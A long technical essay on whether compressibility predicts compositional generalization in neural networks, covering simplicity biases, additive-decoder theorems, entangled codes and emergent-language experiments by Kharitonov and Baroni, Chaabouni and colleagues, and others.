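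Even when everyone agrees on the code, the shortest rule can be wrong because some combinations are real exceptions. Someone who knows "nest" and "egg" but has never come across "nest egg" will apply the usual rule and miss the meaning. Better compression would not help, because nothing in the person's experience indicates that this phrase is irregular.

The simplest rule that fits the training data can fail on a missing combination even when the true rule is a single multiplication without exceptions. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, and measures simplicity by degree, the largest number of inputs that the formula multiplies together. Suppose there are two inputs, the right answer is always their product, and training leaves out the case where both are −1. On the three remaining cases, x1·x2 equals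 x1 + x2 − 1, which has a lower degree because it doesn't multiply the inputs. On the withheld case, the lower-degree formula gives −3, while the right answer is +1. The paper shows that a lower-degree formula also replaces the product of more than two inputs when training leaves out one combination of their values.

A learner can also fail to find the shortest rule even when that rule is right. Earlier work had established that networks are biased toward low-degree solutions when inputs are +1 or −1. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) shows that this bias can break down for other kinds of input outside a "small features" regime. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* includes results on "chaotic" networks, whose starting weights make the output very sensitive to small changes in the input. Their bias against complex functions was too weak, and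 their error could be as large as that of a learner with no bias toward any function.

### Getting from a new input to an answer

Even if the simple rule is correct for the new combinations, the network may not use it. The semantics function f takes a list of parts, such as "red, square", whereas an image network takes pixels. We use f to summarize the representations that the encoder produced, but the encoder does not compute f, so it could still give a photograph of a red square the row that f assigns to a red circle.

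The premise about the encoder is most plausible when the input is already divided into parts, as a written command is, or when the network applies the same computation to each part separately. It is much less plausible when the encoder has to identify the parts in an image that shows them together for the first time.

The readout then has to handle a representation it has never received. Even a linear readout, which seems safest because it can't store a separate answer for every row, can fail on a representation that is a perfect sum of parts. For example, a readout could be trained to report colour on red circles, blue circles and blue squares, with red squares withheld. It could add +1 for red, −1 for blue, 0 for a circle and −2 for a square, then answer "red" if the total is positive and "blue" if it is negative. The totals for the three training objects are +1, −1 and −3, so all three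 answers are correct. The total for a red square is −1, so the readout wrongly answers "blue".

The readout relied on squareness to predict blue, which worked in training because every square was blue. The error would disappear if shape did not affect the colour decision, and the right angles in Uselis and colleagues' theorem rule out this kind of interference between attributes. A representation can have a short description without those right angles, since two vectors for colour and two for shape take about the same space to describe whatever the angles between them.

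### Proofs that assume more

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) points out that models can agree on everything observed and still differ outside the observed range, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption about which functions are possible. In several theories, this assumption is that parts combine in a particular way.

The simplest assumption is addition. Suppose that the row for each object on the grid is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. For a withheld colour c and shape s, pick another colour c′ and another shape s′ from outside the withheld groups. Then

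row(c, s) = row(c, s′) + row(c′, s) − row(c′, s′)

All three objects on the right appear in training, so together they determine the row for the withheld object. The rule with the exception can't be written as such a sum, so the additive assumption excludes it, whereas that rule's extra 20 bits only made it less likely.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a result for a much wider class of functions:

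f(z) = C(φ_1(z_1), …, φ_K(z_K))

Here z_1 to z_K are the attributes of the K parts, each φ turns one part into an intermediate result, such as an image of one object, and C combines these results. Their theorem guarantees that a model that is right on the training distribution is also right on all new combinations, under some smoothness assumptions and these main conditions:

- The model uses the same combining function C as the true process.
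- Every value of every part occurs somewhere in training.
- The training combinations are varied enough to reveal each part in full. If one object always hides half of another, no model can learn what the hidden half looks like.
- The model fits the training distribution perfectly.

They tested the theorem by training networks to draw two small shapes, called sprites, from a list of each sprite's position, shape, size and colour. In the main experiment, one sprite varied freely while the other stayed at or near a base setting, so most pairs of sprites never occurred in training. They compared two models with about the same number of weights. One draws each sprite separately and then overlays the drawings, while the other is a single network that draws the whole picture. They scored the drawings with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture.

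| Network and training data | R² on the training distribution | R² on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, random combinations | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| Single network, one sprite varies at a time | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| Separate drawing, one sprite varies at a time | 0.957 | 0.951 |

Both networks received the true attributes as input, already divided into parts, so this is a fairly clean test of the readout premise. The single network failed it. Its score with random training data shows that it had the capacity to draw all the combinations, so it failed because of what it learned from the restricted data.

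Breaking the theorem's conditions also made the network that draws the sprites separately generalize worse. When the training data never included certain positions, its overall R² fell to 0.895, with the errors concentrated at those positions. When the two sprites were always so close together that one permanently covered part of the other, R² fell to 0.589. But another version, with a more complex way of overlaying the sprites, reached 0.979 even though it could not satisfy the condition on variety. The conditions are therefore sufficient for generalization but not always necessary. The theorem also gives no error estimate for a model that fits its training data only approximately, and it requires the combining function to be known in advance, which Wiedemer and colleagues note is not the case for language.

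Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use an autoencoder that is not given the true attributes. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The decoder is additive, meaning that it draws one image for each block of numbers and sums these images. They prove that if the true images also have this form and some further conditions hold, perfect reconstruction forces each block to correspond to one true part. The decoder is then also correct for new combinations of the parts.

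Their experiment has a withheld corner much like the one on the grid. The images show two balls at different heights, and in training the balls are never both in the upper half. On images from the missing region, the numbers from the additive model matched the true heights with a score of 89.5 out of 100, against 73.7 for a model with an ordinary decoder. The additive model could also draw both balls in the upper half, which the ordinary one could not. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that separating the parts is not enough for extrapolation, and that one also has to restrict the decoder.

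Even with an additive decoder, the encoder may fail on new combinations. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) study representations with a separate "slot" of numbers for each object. They prove that an additive decoder will correctly draw any new combination of slots, but ordinary training doesn't ensure that the encoder recovers the right slots from an image of that combination. They therefore add a second training objective that mixes slots from different training images, has the decoder draw the resulting scene, and penalizes the encoder if it doesn't recover those slots. They prove that the whole system generalizes when this penalty is at its minimum. In a related experiment in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025), encoders trained without a decoder scored close to zero on new combinations,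 while models with a decoder scored about 79 to 83 per cent.

The assumptions behind these guarantees limit what a model can represent. An additive decoder can't represent one object hiding another, because the hidden object would still show through in the sum. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) calls the additive assumption restrictive and replaces it with additive "energy", which sums scores for how well each part fits an image instead of summing the parts themselves. Elmoznino and colleagues object that building such rigid structure into a model may reduce its performance. They hope that a definition based on compression can also explain why looser methods, such as training larger models on more data, sometimes lead to compositional generalization.

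Other theories come closer to making simplicity a condition. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) proves a guarantee for new combinations of known parts. The guarantee depends on a measure of compositional complexity and holds only in a simplified setting where the model already fits every training example closely. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, gives a necessary and sufficient condition, with a proof checked by computer. The first half of the condition resembles compression, since each component of the network must encode enough information for the training data and nothing redundant. The second half requires the network's computation to follow the same hierarchy of parts as the task. C(Z) can't show whether a network meets this second requirement, because two networks that compute in different ways can produce the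 same table Z on the inputs we have measured.

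## Short in whose language? How the choice of code changes the prediction

A description length is always a length in some code. The bit counts for the grid have so far assumed a compact, ordinary programming language, and the choice of language hardly matters when we compare a dictionary with a list of 961 names. But when two rules are both short, the choice can decide which one counts as simpler. A rule that takes one line of code may still be hard for a neural network to learn.

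### How far two languages can disagree

The invariance theorem sets a limit on the disagreement. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it for two general-purpose languages, which we can call A and B:

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

Here c depends on the two languages but not on the object x. The proof is short:

1. Write an interpreter in language A that runs programs written in language B.
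2. Take the shortest B program that outputs x and put the interpreter in front of it. The result is an A program that outputs x.
3. K_A(x) is therefore at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. Swapping A and B gives the limit in the other direction.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of c. Suppose it is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, which would be very little for an interpreter. On the grid, the list takes 9,522 bits and the dictionary 307, so the list stays longer in either language. With a third attribute, the figures are about 443,000 and 460, and the constant matters even less. But adding 1,000 bits to the dictionary would raise the Occam bound on its error from 28 per cent to 118 per cent, and a bound above 100 per cent guarantees nothing.

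The lengths of two short rules may differ by a few dozen bits however large the grid becomes. In that case, there is always a language in which the longer rule becomes the shorter one.

Elmoznino and colleagues call the worry about the choice of language "often overblown". They recommend "reasonable" languages, which have no built-in commands for the particular object being described, and expect description lengths in these languages to differ by only a small constant. They are probably right for a table with thousands of rows of network activations, but the experiment on the grid of 961 objects reveals a problem that a reasonable programming language does not solve.

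### Two hand-coded languages

Kharitonov and Baroni compared two languages for the grid, with the colours and shapes numbered. The identity code, which is the word-by-word language, repeats the two numbers. In the entangled code, the first symbol is the colour minus the shape and the second is the colour plus the shape, both modulo 31, so counting restarts at 0 after 30. Colour 5 with shape 9 becomes the message 27, 14. Neither symbol alone helps identify the colour or the shape. For example, a first symbol of 27 occurs exactly once with each of the 31 colours.

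The receiver had to output two numbers, and there were three versions of its task:

- In the identity task, it reported the colour and the shape.
- In the entangled task, it reported the colour minus the shape and the colour plus the shape, modulo 31.
- In the linear task, it reported two other mixtures. Each came from multiplying the colour and the shape by fixed whole numbers, adding the results and a constant, and taking the total modulo 31.

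The receivers were LSTMs and GRUs, two common designs of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a message one symbol at a time, updating an internal state as it goes. Kharitonov and Baroni trained each combination of language, task and design 20 times from different random starting points. They trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and held out a random fifth of the objects.

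| Language | Task | Test accuracy, LSTM | Test accuracy, GRU | Epochs to fit training data, LSTM | Epochs to fit training data, GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Entangled | Identity | 0.08 | 0.10 | 20.1 | 37.2 |
| Identity | Entangled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 20.1 | 57.4 |
| Entangled | Entangled | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Identity | Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 94.0 |
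| Entangled | Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 | 91.5 |

All the receivers answered perfectly in training, but they generalized only when each output was a copy of one symbol. The entangled code worked as well for the entangled task as the identity code did for the identity task. Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that a compositional language has no special advantage independent of the task. They suggest that researchers should perhaps stop treating compositionality as a goal and aim directly for properties such as fast learning and generalization.

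In their second experiment, mixing the attributes did not hurt learning or generalization. The sender described points inside a circle, using one symbol for each coordinate on a scale of 100 steps. In the alternative language, the sender first rotated the plane by 45 degrees, which made the two symbols proportional to the difference and the sum of the coordinates. An LSTM was trained to recover the original coordinates from 1,000 points and tested on another 1,000, with ten runs per language. The error fell at about the same rate for both languages, on training and test points alike, because a linear output layer can learn a rotation as easily as it learns to copy.

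Sums and differences were therefore not enough to make a receiver fail. On the grid, the sums also wrapped around at 31, and the receiver had to choose among 31 unordered answers instead of giving a position on a line. The experiments also differed in other settings, so they don't show which difference mattered.

### A formula of 23 characters

The entangled code is easy to undo with arithmetic. Adding the two symbols cancels the shape and leaves twice the colour. To halve a number modulo 31, we can multiply it by 16, because 2 × 16 is 32, which is 1 modulo 31. If the symbols are m_1 and m_2, then

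colour = 16 × (m_1 + m_2) mod 31

shape = 16 × (m_2 − m_1) mod 31

The numbers in the message 27, 14 add up to 41, which is 10 modulo 31. Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160, which is 5 modulo 31, the correct colour.

As code, the two formulas take about 23 characters, while copying both symbols takes three. At eight bits per character, that is about 184 bits versus 24. Neither program needs a dictionary, because the messages use the attributes' own numbers. Both programs are far shorter than the full list, which takes 9,522 bits, so both languages are highly compressible. The gap stays almost the same on larger grids with an odd number of values, since only the multiplier and the modulus change.

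An unusual programming language could reverse the order. Suppose its built-in command for reading a message returned 16 × (m_1 + m_2) and 16 × (m_2 − m_1), modulo 31, instead of the symbols themselves. A program in that language would need three characters to decode the entangled code and about 17 to decode the identity code. This is the "grue" problem again, with arithmetic in place of colour words. Even ordinary languages give a wrong prediction here, because they include modular arithmetic, which makes the entangled code short.

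For a rule of 184 bits, the Occam bound on the error is about 17 per cent, but the receivers got 90 to 92 per cent of the new objects wrong. The bound would have applied if they had learned the formula, but they fitted the training messages in some other way. The linear task's rule is also short. Six numbers between 0 and 30 determine it, which takes about 30 bits plus a line of code, yet every receiver failed on the task with both languages.

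### Can a recurrent network learn the formula?

At least some recurrent networks can do modular arithmetic. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a plain recurrent network to add two numbers modulo 113, using a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 4,000 epochs, its loss on the remaining 70 per cent was zero.

The network solved the problem by placing each number on a circle, so that adding numbers became adding angles. An angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero, which handles the wrap-around. The network did this at six frequencies, or speeds of going around the circle. Removing any one of them from the output layer left accuracy above 99 per cent. Removing four reduced it to 28.3 per cent, and removing all six reduced it to chance.

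Longer training doesn't explain why this network succeeded and Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers failed. Their receivers trained in batches of 32 objects, so they got about 12,000 weight updates in 500 epochs, while Rangamani's network got one per epoch. But Rangamani used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and Kharitonov and Baroni list none among their settings. The tasks and the amount of data also differed. We therefore can't say what would have made their receivers succeed, only that the failure was specific to that training set-up and doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general.

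Research on other small networks suggests that training, and even chance, affects which rule a network learns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that a network that can represent modular addition with circles will not necessarily learn to do so. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting weights of two-layer networks determine which frequencies they use. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore learn different internal codes for the same sums.

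A network can also contain most of a short rule without giving the right answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40 per cent. Idealized networks built from the angles extracted from their weights scored 95.8 per cent. The paper argues that grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it gets new cases right, sharpens a rule that is already present.

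### When the learner is the code

Prequential coding uses a learner in place of a programming language. It adds up the bits needed to encode each item, given the learner's predictions from earlier items. A regularity takes few bits to encode if the learner can pick it up from a few examples, even if it would take a long program to express.

This makes the score conditional on the learner. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) explain in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the prequential code length is an upper bound on K only after we add the learner's description length. Otherwise, a learner that contained the dataset could encode it in zero bits, much like a programming language with a built-in command that prints it. For a network that starts from random weights, the extra term is mainly the training code. Even a compact training script would be longer than the 307-bit dictionary,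 so the full bound would be of little use on the grid. The published C^L scores omit the term, so they compare languages only for one particular network.

The coding method affects the measured description length even when the network is fixed. Finzi and colleagues estimated the description length of trained models from the area between the learning curve and its final height, and also by a more rigorous method in which one network trains on data generated by another. The first estimate was typically several times larger than the second, although the two correlated well. C^L uses the same area to estimate K(f), so its comparisons between languages are probably more reliable than its absolute scores.

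We can estimate how the entangled code would score with an LSTM as the learner. After training on 769 objects, Kharitonov and Baroni's LSTM got 8 per cent of new objects right. Suppose it gave its best guess a probability of 8 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other 960 objects. The next object would then cost about 9.5 bits, compared with 9.91 for a learner that has learned nothing. C^L would come out close to 1, the same as for 961 unrelated names. (This assumes that a correct answer needs both attributes. If the 8 per cent refers to single attributes, the cost is even closer to 9.91 bits.)

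Unlike K, the prequential score therefore matches the outcome of the experiment, but largely by repeating the experiment. Predicting the 770th object after training on 769 random ones is Kharitonov and Baroni's test with a single test item. The terms in the last fifth of the sum repeat this test, each with slightly more training data. As Finzi and colleagues note, prequential losses are in effect estimates of test loss.

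A high score almost guarantees good results on a random split. If C^L is 31, the average object takes 0.32 bits to encode, which means the model typically assigns a probability of about 80 per cent to the right answer. Objects usually take fewer bits as training data accumulate, so this probability will be higher for the last objects.

A low score constrains accuracy on the last fifth of the objects less than a high score does. Suppose one learner needs the full 9.91 bits for each of the first 100 objects and none afterwards, while another needs the full 9.91 bits for each of the first 500 and none afterwards. Their scores are 9.6 and 1.9, but both are perfect on the last fifth. Because the score also reflects how quickly a learner learns, its definition only partly guarantees that it will agree with accuracy on a random split.

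The overlap shrinks further if the data contain repeats, as they did when Elmoznino and colleagues scored emergent languages with 50 messages per object. If their 3,200 pairs were in random order, fewer than one of the 64 objects, on average, would still be new after about 300 pairs. Repeats make the score less circular but also less informative about new combinations.

### Putting the withheld corner last

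A prequential score normally uses the data in random order, so it measures generalization to a random split. The order makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity, because describing one part of the data and then the rest, given the first part, takes about the same number of bits whichever part comes first.

The order of data can matter a great deal for learners with limited computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the position first. With enough computing power, the models predicted the position-first format less well but extracted more structure from it. This experiment changed the order within each game, but the order of whole items can also affect the score.

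A hypothetical learner on the grid handles the identity code perfectly unless its training data have a systematic gap. If 14 colours never appear with 14 shapes, it learns to treat those 196 combinations as nearly impossible. In random order, about 20 of the first 100 objects come from these combinations, so the data have no such gap and the score can approach 31.

The 196 corner objects could instead come last, with training stopped before they begin. If the learner then gives each correct object a probability of 1 in 1,000, each takes about 10 bits to encode. Together they add about 1,950 bits to the original 307, and C^L falls to 4.2, even though the language, the learner and the 961 objects are the same as before.

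If the learner kept training on the corner objects, a few examples might be enough to correct it, and the total code length would barely show the failure. Only the predictions it makes before training on any corner object test compositional generalization. But the code lengths under those predictions sum to the test loss on the compositional split, so using that sum to predict the test loss would be circular.

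### Separating the score from the test

Researchers therefore have to choose between two kinds of score, each with a flaw. Under a learner-free score such as K, all six pairings in Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment count as simple, although the receivers failed on four of them. A prequential score reflects how easily a particular network learns, but it comes close to measuring generalization rather than predicting it.

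The best reply is to keep the prequential score but compute it on different data from the test. On the grid, this would mean scoring the 765 objects outside the corner in random order, then measuring accuracy on the 196 inside it. The two results could easily disagree, as they would for a learner that adopted the dictionary with the exception. If better scores outside the corner still went with higher accuracy inside it, this would be evidence that the learner's preference for simple rules extends to new combinations.

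Some earlier work has used learning curves to forecast performance on different data. Finzi and colleagues define "epiplexity" as the length of the model in the shortest description that a learner with limited computing power could use for a dataset. They report that epiplexity correlates with generalization outside the training distribution, but warn that it does not guarantee good performance on a specific task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) builds on this work to choose training data.

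This supports separating score and test more than it supports the claim about compressibility. Epiplexity and K(f) are estimated from the same area of the learning curve. Finzi and colleagues look for data that make this area large, because they reason that a model that has absorbed more structure has more to reuse elsewhere. C^L, however, is higher when the area is small. The two goals are compatible, because epiplexity concerns which data to train on and C^L concerns how messages map to meanings. But evidence that high-epiplexity data help does not show that a short semantics function helps.

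We could also compute the score with one network and measure accuracy with another. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiment, LSTM and GRU accuracies were within two percentage points of each other in all six pairings. A GRU's prequential score would probably have predicted where an LSTM would fail, even though the GRU took up to 3.4 times as many epochs to fit the training data. The score might not have predicted the accuracy of a recurrent network trained by Rangamani's method, which could perhaps have learned to decode the entangled code.

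## Do emergent languages that score as more compositional generalize better?

Kharitonov and Baroni wrote their languages by hand, so they could choose how regular each one was. When two networks have to develop a language together, the result is usually messier and differs from run to run, which lets researchers compare many languages. Chaabouni and colleagues did this on a large scale. They measured compositionality with topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and found almost no correlation between these scores and how well a language generalized. The scores are proxies, and neither Chaabouni and colleagues nor the researchers who later disputed their result computed a description length. The result therefore doesn't show that compressibility fails to predict generalization.

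### Two networks invent a code

The game uses the same grid of 961 objects, and the receiver still has to report every attribute from the sender's message, but now the sender has to learn too. Training adjusts the receiver's weights to make the right values more probable. Error signals can't pass back through discrete symbols, so the sender learns by trial and error, and messages that led to better guesses become more likely.

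Nothing in this procedure rewards a word-by-word language. Any code will do if the receiver can decode it.

Chaabouni and colleagues varied the number of attributes from two to four and the number of values per attribute from 4 to 100. The alphabets had between 5 and 100 symbols, and messages were up to eight symbols long, always with at least as many possible messages as objects. They usually trained ten pairs of networks per setting, from different random starting weights. In each run they held out a random tenth of the objects. They kept only the runs with training accuracy above 99.9 per cent, so any errors on the held-out objects were failures to generalize rather than failures to learn the game. They computed the scores from the training objects alone, so the score and the test shared no data.

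### Accuracy followed the size of the grid

The number of possible objects strongly predicted accuracy on new combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.86. When objects had two attributes with 100 values each, pairs of agents got most held-out objects right, but with ten values each they got all of them wrong, even when Chaabouni and colleagues used smaller networks to discourage memorization.

A larger grid also means more training examples. To separate the two effects, Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from each of three grids, with 100, 140 and 200 values per attribute, and again trained on 90 per cent of them. The number of examples stayed the same, but the sample went from including every possible object to including a quarter of them. Accuracy on held-out objects fell from 92.7 per cent to 66.7 and then 22.8. They conclude that networks generalize when the training data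 pairs each value with many values of the other attribute.

That is plausible, but grid size also determined whether a word-by-word language with fixed positions was possible. It was possible on the smallest grid but not on the larger ones, which had 140 or 200 values per attribute. Messages had three symbols from an alphabet of 100, so one symbol could not name every value of an attribute on the larger grids, and giving each attribute two positions of its own would have taken four symbols.

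### Four settings out of 141

Within each setting, Chaabouni and colleagues correlated the scores with accuracy on new combinations. The correlation was significant (p < 0.01) for at least one score in only 4 of 141 settings. It was significant in three settings for topographic similarity, three for positional disentanglement, and one for bag-of-symbols disentanglement. We would expect one or two significant settings per score by chance.

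They looked more closely at the setting with two attributes of 100 values and three-symbol messages. Among languages with more than 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations, the scores varied widely:

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Positional disentanglement | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.11 | 0.64 |

So a high score is not necessary for generalization on a random split. It is harder to say whether the scores are uncorrelated with accuracy, because a real correlation could easily have gone undetected.

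With only ten runs, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at this level. If the true correlation were 0.5 in every setting, roughly 15 of the 141 settings would be significant. If it were 0.3, only four or five would be. The published counts make a strong correlation across all settings unlikely, but they are consistent with either a weak correlation or none.

The other difficulty is restricted range. A correlation shrinks when one of the quantities hardly varies, just as height says little about success among professional basketball players. A standard formula gives the size of the effect:

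r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over the full range, u is the fraction of the original standard deviation that remains, and r′ is the correlation we observe over the restricted range. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter. If the full-range correlation is 0.6 and 30 per cent of the standard deviation remains, we observe a correlation of only 0.22.

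Accuracy varied little in many settings, since pairs on small grids got almost everything wrong and pairs on large ones got almost everything right. Chaabouni and colleagues note that even their most compositional languages scored far below the maximum of 1, and that on large grids the networks needed several times as many possible messages as objects to learn the game at all. On the 100-by-100 grid with two-symbol messages, where a perfect word-by-word language would have fitted exactly, none of the runs succeeded. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well such a language would have generalized compared with the rest.

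Chaabouni and colleagues pooled the successful runs from all settings and, for each of three measures of compositionality, selected the languages that scored above 0.5. Of the languages with high positional disentanglement, 90 per cent had more than 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50 per cent of those with high bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11 per cent of those with high topographic similarity. The researchers describe positional disentanglement as sufficient for generalization, although one in ten of the languages that scored high on it did not exceed 80 per cent accuracy.

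These percentages are difficult to interpret because they pool results from different settings. Topographic similarity tended to be higher when there were fewer possible messages, but a small set of messages is only feasible with few objects, and pairs rarely generalized on small grids. The 11 per cent may therefore reflect grid size more than topographic similarity. The 90 per cent also needs a baseline, because it means less if most languages from the same settings pass 80 per cent.

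### How a leaky code generalizes

One language from the 100-by-100 grid shows how a code can be partly entangled and still generalize. It had more than 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations and a positional disentanglement of 0.70. If we call the attributes colour and shape, the third symbol carried about 96 per cent of the information about colour, and the second carried about 90 per cent of the information about shape. The first carried some information about both.

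To find out what each symbol contributed, Chaabouni and colleagues shuffled symbols between messages and gave the altered messages to the trained receiver. Shuffling the first position, for example, gives each message the first symbol of another message. They did the same with a far more entangled language, which also had more than 99 per cent accuracy but a positional disentanglement of 0.05. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing an attribute at random would be correct about 1 per cent of the time.

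| Symbols left in place | Leaky: colour | Leaky: shape | Leaky: both | Entangled: colour | Entangled: shape | Entangled: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third only | 89 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Second and third | 89 | 69 | 61 | 31 | 18 | 6 |
| First and third | 100 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 25 | 8 |
| First and second | 1 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 20 | 3 |

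In the leaky language, the third symbol alone is enough to identify the colour 89 per cent of the time, and the second symbol alone is enough to identify the shape 68 per cent of the time. Adding the first symbol raises both figures to 100. The sender used only 98 different symbols in third position and 96 in second, so some of them had to stand for more than one value, and the first symbol shows which value is meant.

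Describing a new combination of colour and shape therefore mostly requires two familiar symbols. The shuffling shows that the receiver needs the right first symbol, but not how the sender picks that symbol for a combination it has never described.

The leaky language is also fairly compressible. Identifying all 10,000 objects takes about 132,900 bits. A program that ignores the first symbol and uses one dictionary for colours and another for shapes takes about 1,300 bits. The reported information about each attribute implies a remaining ambiguity of about 0.9 bits per object, or 8,800 bits in total. With some extra bits to record which values share a symbol, C^L is at least about 10, compared with 100 for a perfect word-by-word language and 1 for unrelated names. The true figure is higher if the first symbol follows a rule.

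The same method doesn't give a useful estimate for the entangled language, because none of its symbols carries even half the information about either attribute. The language could follow a short formula, like Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code, or be a long list of special cases that the two networks share.

### New receivers for old languages

The scores did much better at predicting how easily a new receiver would learn a finished language. Chaabouni and colleagues ran 30 games on the 100-by-100 grid and selected the pairs with at least 80 per cent accuracy on new combinations. They froze each sender and trained new receivers from scratch, three per language for each of three designs. Two were GRUs, one as large as the original receiver and one with a tenth as many hidden units. The third was a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once. For three-symbol messages,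 the rank correlations were nearly the same whichever score they used:

| New receiver | Score and learning speed | Score and accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, 500 hidden units | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.79 to 0.81 |
| GRU, 50 hidden units | 0.68 to 0.71 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Results for other message lengths were similar, except that the correlations weakened at twelve symbols and mostly disappeared when the alphabet had only 50.

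These results partly answer the restricted-range objection. The languages came from the same setting as those in the close-up comparison, and selecting the better pairs could only have narrowed the range of the original accuracies. The scores still varied enough to produce correlations of about 0.8, so too little variation in the scores can't fully explain why they didn't predict the original receivers' accuracy. Ceiling effects in that accuracy and the small number of runs still could.

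Learning speed for a new receiver is the closest thing in this study to a compression score. Chaabouni and colleagues measured it as the area under a curve of training accuracy, and a prequential code length is also an area under a learning curve. But their curve tracks accuracy over repeated epochs on the same 9,000 objects, whereas prequential coding scores each object before the learner has trained on it. A receiver might need many epochs to learn a rule that could be inferred from a few hundred objects, as Rangamani's network did with modular addition. The new receivers' accuracy on held-out objects is closer to the last terms of a prequential sum.

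With that caveat, the study suggests that how compressible a language is for a newcomer does not always match how well the original pair generalizes. This makes sense because the sender and receiver adjusted to each other throughout training, so the sender could settle on whatever the receiver found easy to decode. A newcomer has to learn the language as it is. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) makes the related point that accuracy on new inputs depends on both networks, while the language comes from the sender alone. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers were also newcomers, which may be why they failed with an entangled code when Chaabouni and colleagues' original receivers coped with theirs.

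Other experiments with ready-made languages also found that structure helps new learners. *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?* (2023) gave neural networks the same items, in the same order, as people had received in an earlier study of artificial language learning. A review, *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), reports that people, small recurrent networks and the language model GPT-3 all generalized better when the language had more compositional structure.

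### Reconstruction error and two kinds of success

Andreas had already compared his tree reconstruction error with generalization. In his game, the speaker described a pair of objects, each with two attributes, and the listener had to reconstruct the pair, with partial credit allowed. He trained 100 speaker–listener pairs from different random starting weights, withholding a third of the possible object pairs from training.

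Low error, which indicates a more compositional language, went with a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = 0.50), but also with lower reward overall (r = 0.57). Much of this pattern came from trivial languages, such as the one that uses a single message for everything. Such a language has hardly any gap because the listener does equally badly on old and new objects.

Trivial languages don't explain the whole result. Among runs with a reward above 0.5 on withheld objects, the correlation was 0.6 with the gap and 0.38 with overall reward. So even in successful runs, more compositional languages lost less on new objects but tended to earn less reward. Whether they generalize better may therefore depend on whether generalization is measured by the gap or by reward. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by keeping only runs with nearly perfect training accuracy, where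 a smaller gap means higher test accuracy.

Andreas also found languages that generalized about equally well despite different errors. One had an error of 4.30 and a test reward of 0.61, while another had an error of 2.96 and a test reward of 0.59.

### A symbol seen three times

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) object to the random split. They argue that networks can do well on a random sample without compositional structure, and that compositional structure should help when test data differ systematically from training data.

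They used the 100-by-100 grid again, but made the value 0 rare in training, where it appeared only in the pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0). The other 196 pairs containing a 0 formed the out-of-domain test, and a random tenth of the pairs without a 0 served as an ordinary test. They compared Chaabouni and colleagues' networks with a design that uses attention, which lets a network look up individual input symbols as it produces each output. They trained 20 pairs of networks for each design.

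| | Original design | Attention-based design |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary test | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy, out-of-domain test | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Positional disentanglement | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.53 | 0.83 |

In Auersperger and Pecina's experiments, no run with low positional disentanglement or low topographic similarity did well on the out-of-domain test, and many runs that scored high on these measures failed it. They conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for good generalization, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues concluded that it is sufficient but not necessary.

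The experiment shows convincingly that a random split can hide a complete failure to generalize. It is weaker evidence that generalization requires a high compositionality score. The design with attention had both higher scores and better accuracy, but attention could have caused each separately. Auersperger and Pecina also computed the scores from messages about the out-of-domain test objects, so a sender that mishandled the rare value could have lowered both the score and the accuracy, even if the rest of its language was perfectly regular. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement had the opposite relationship to accuracy, so the conclusion depends on the choice of proxy.

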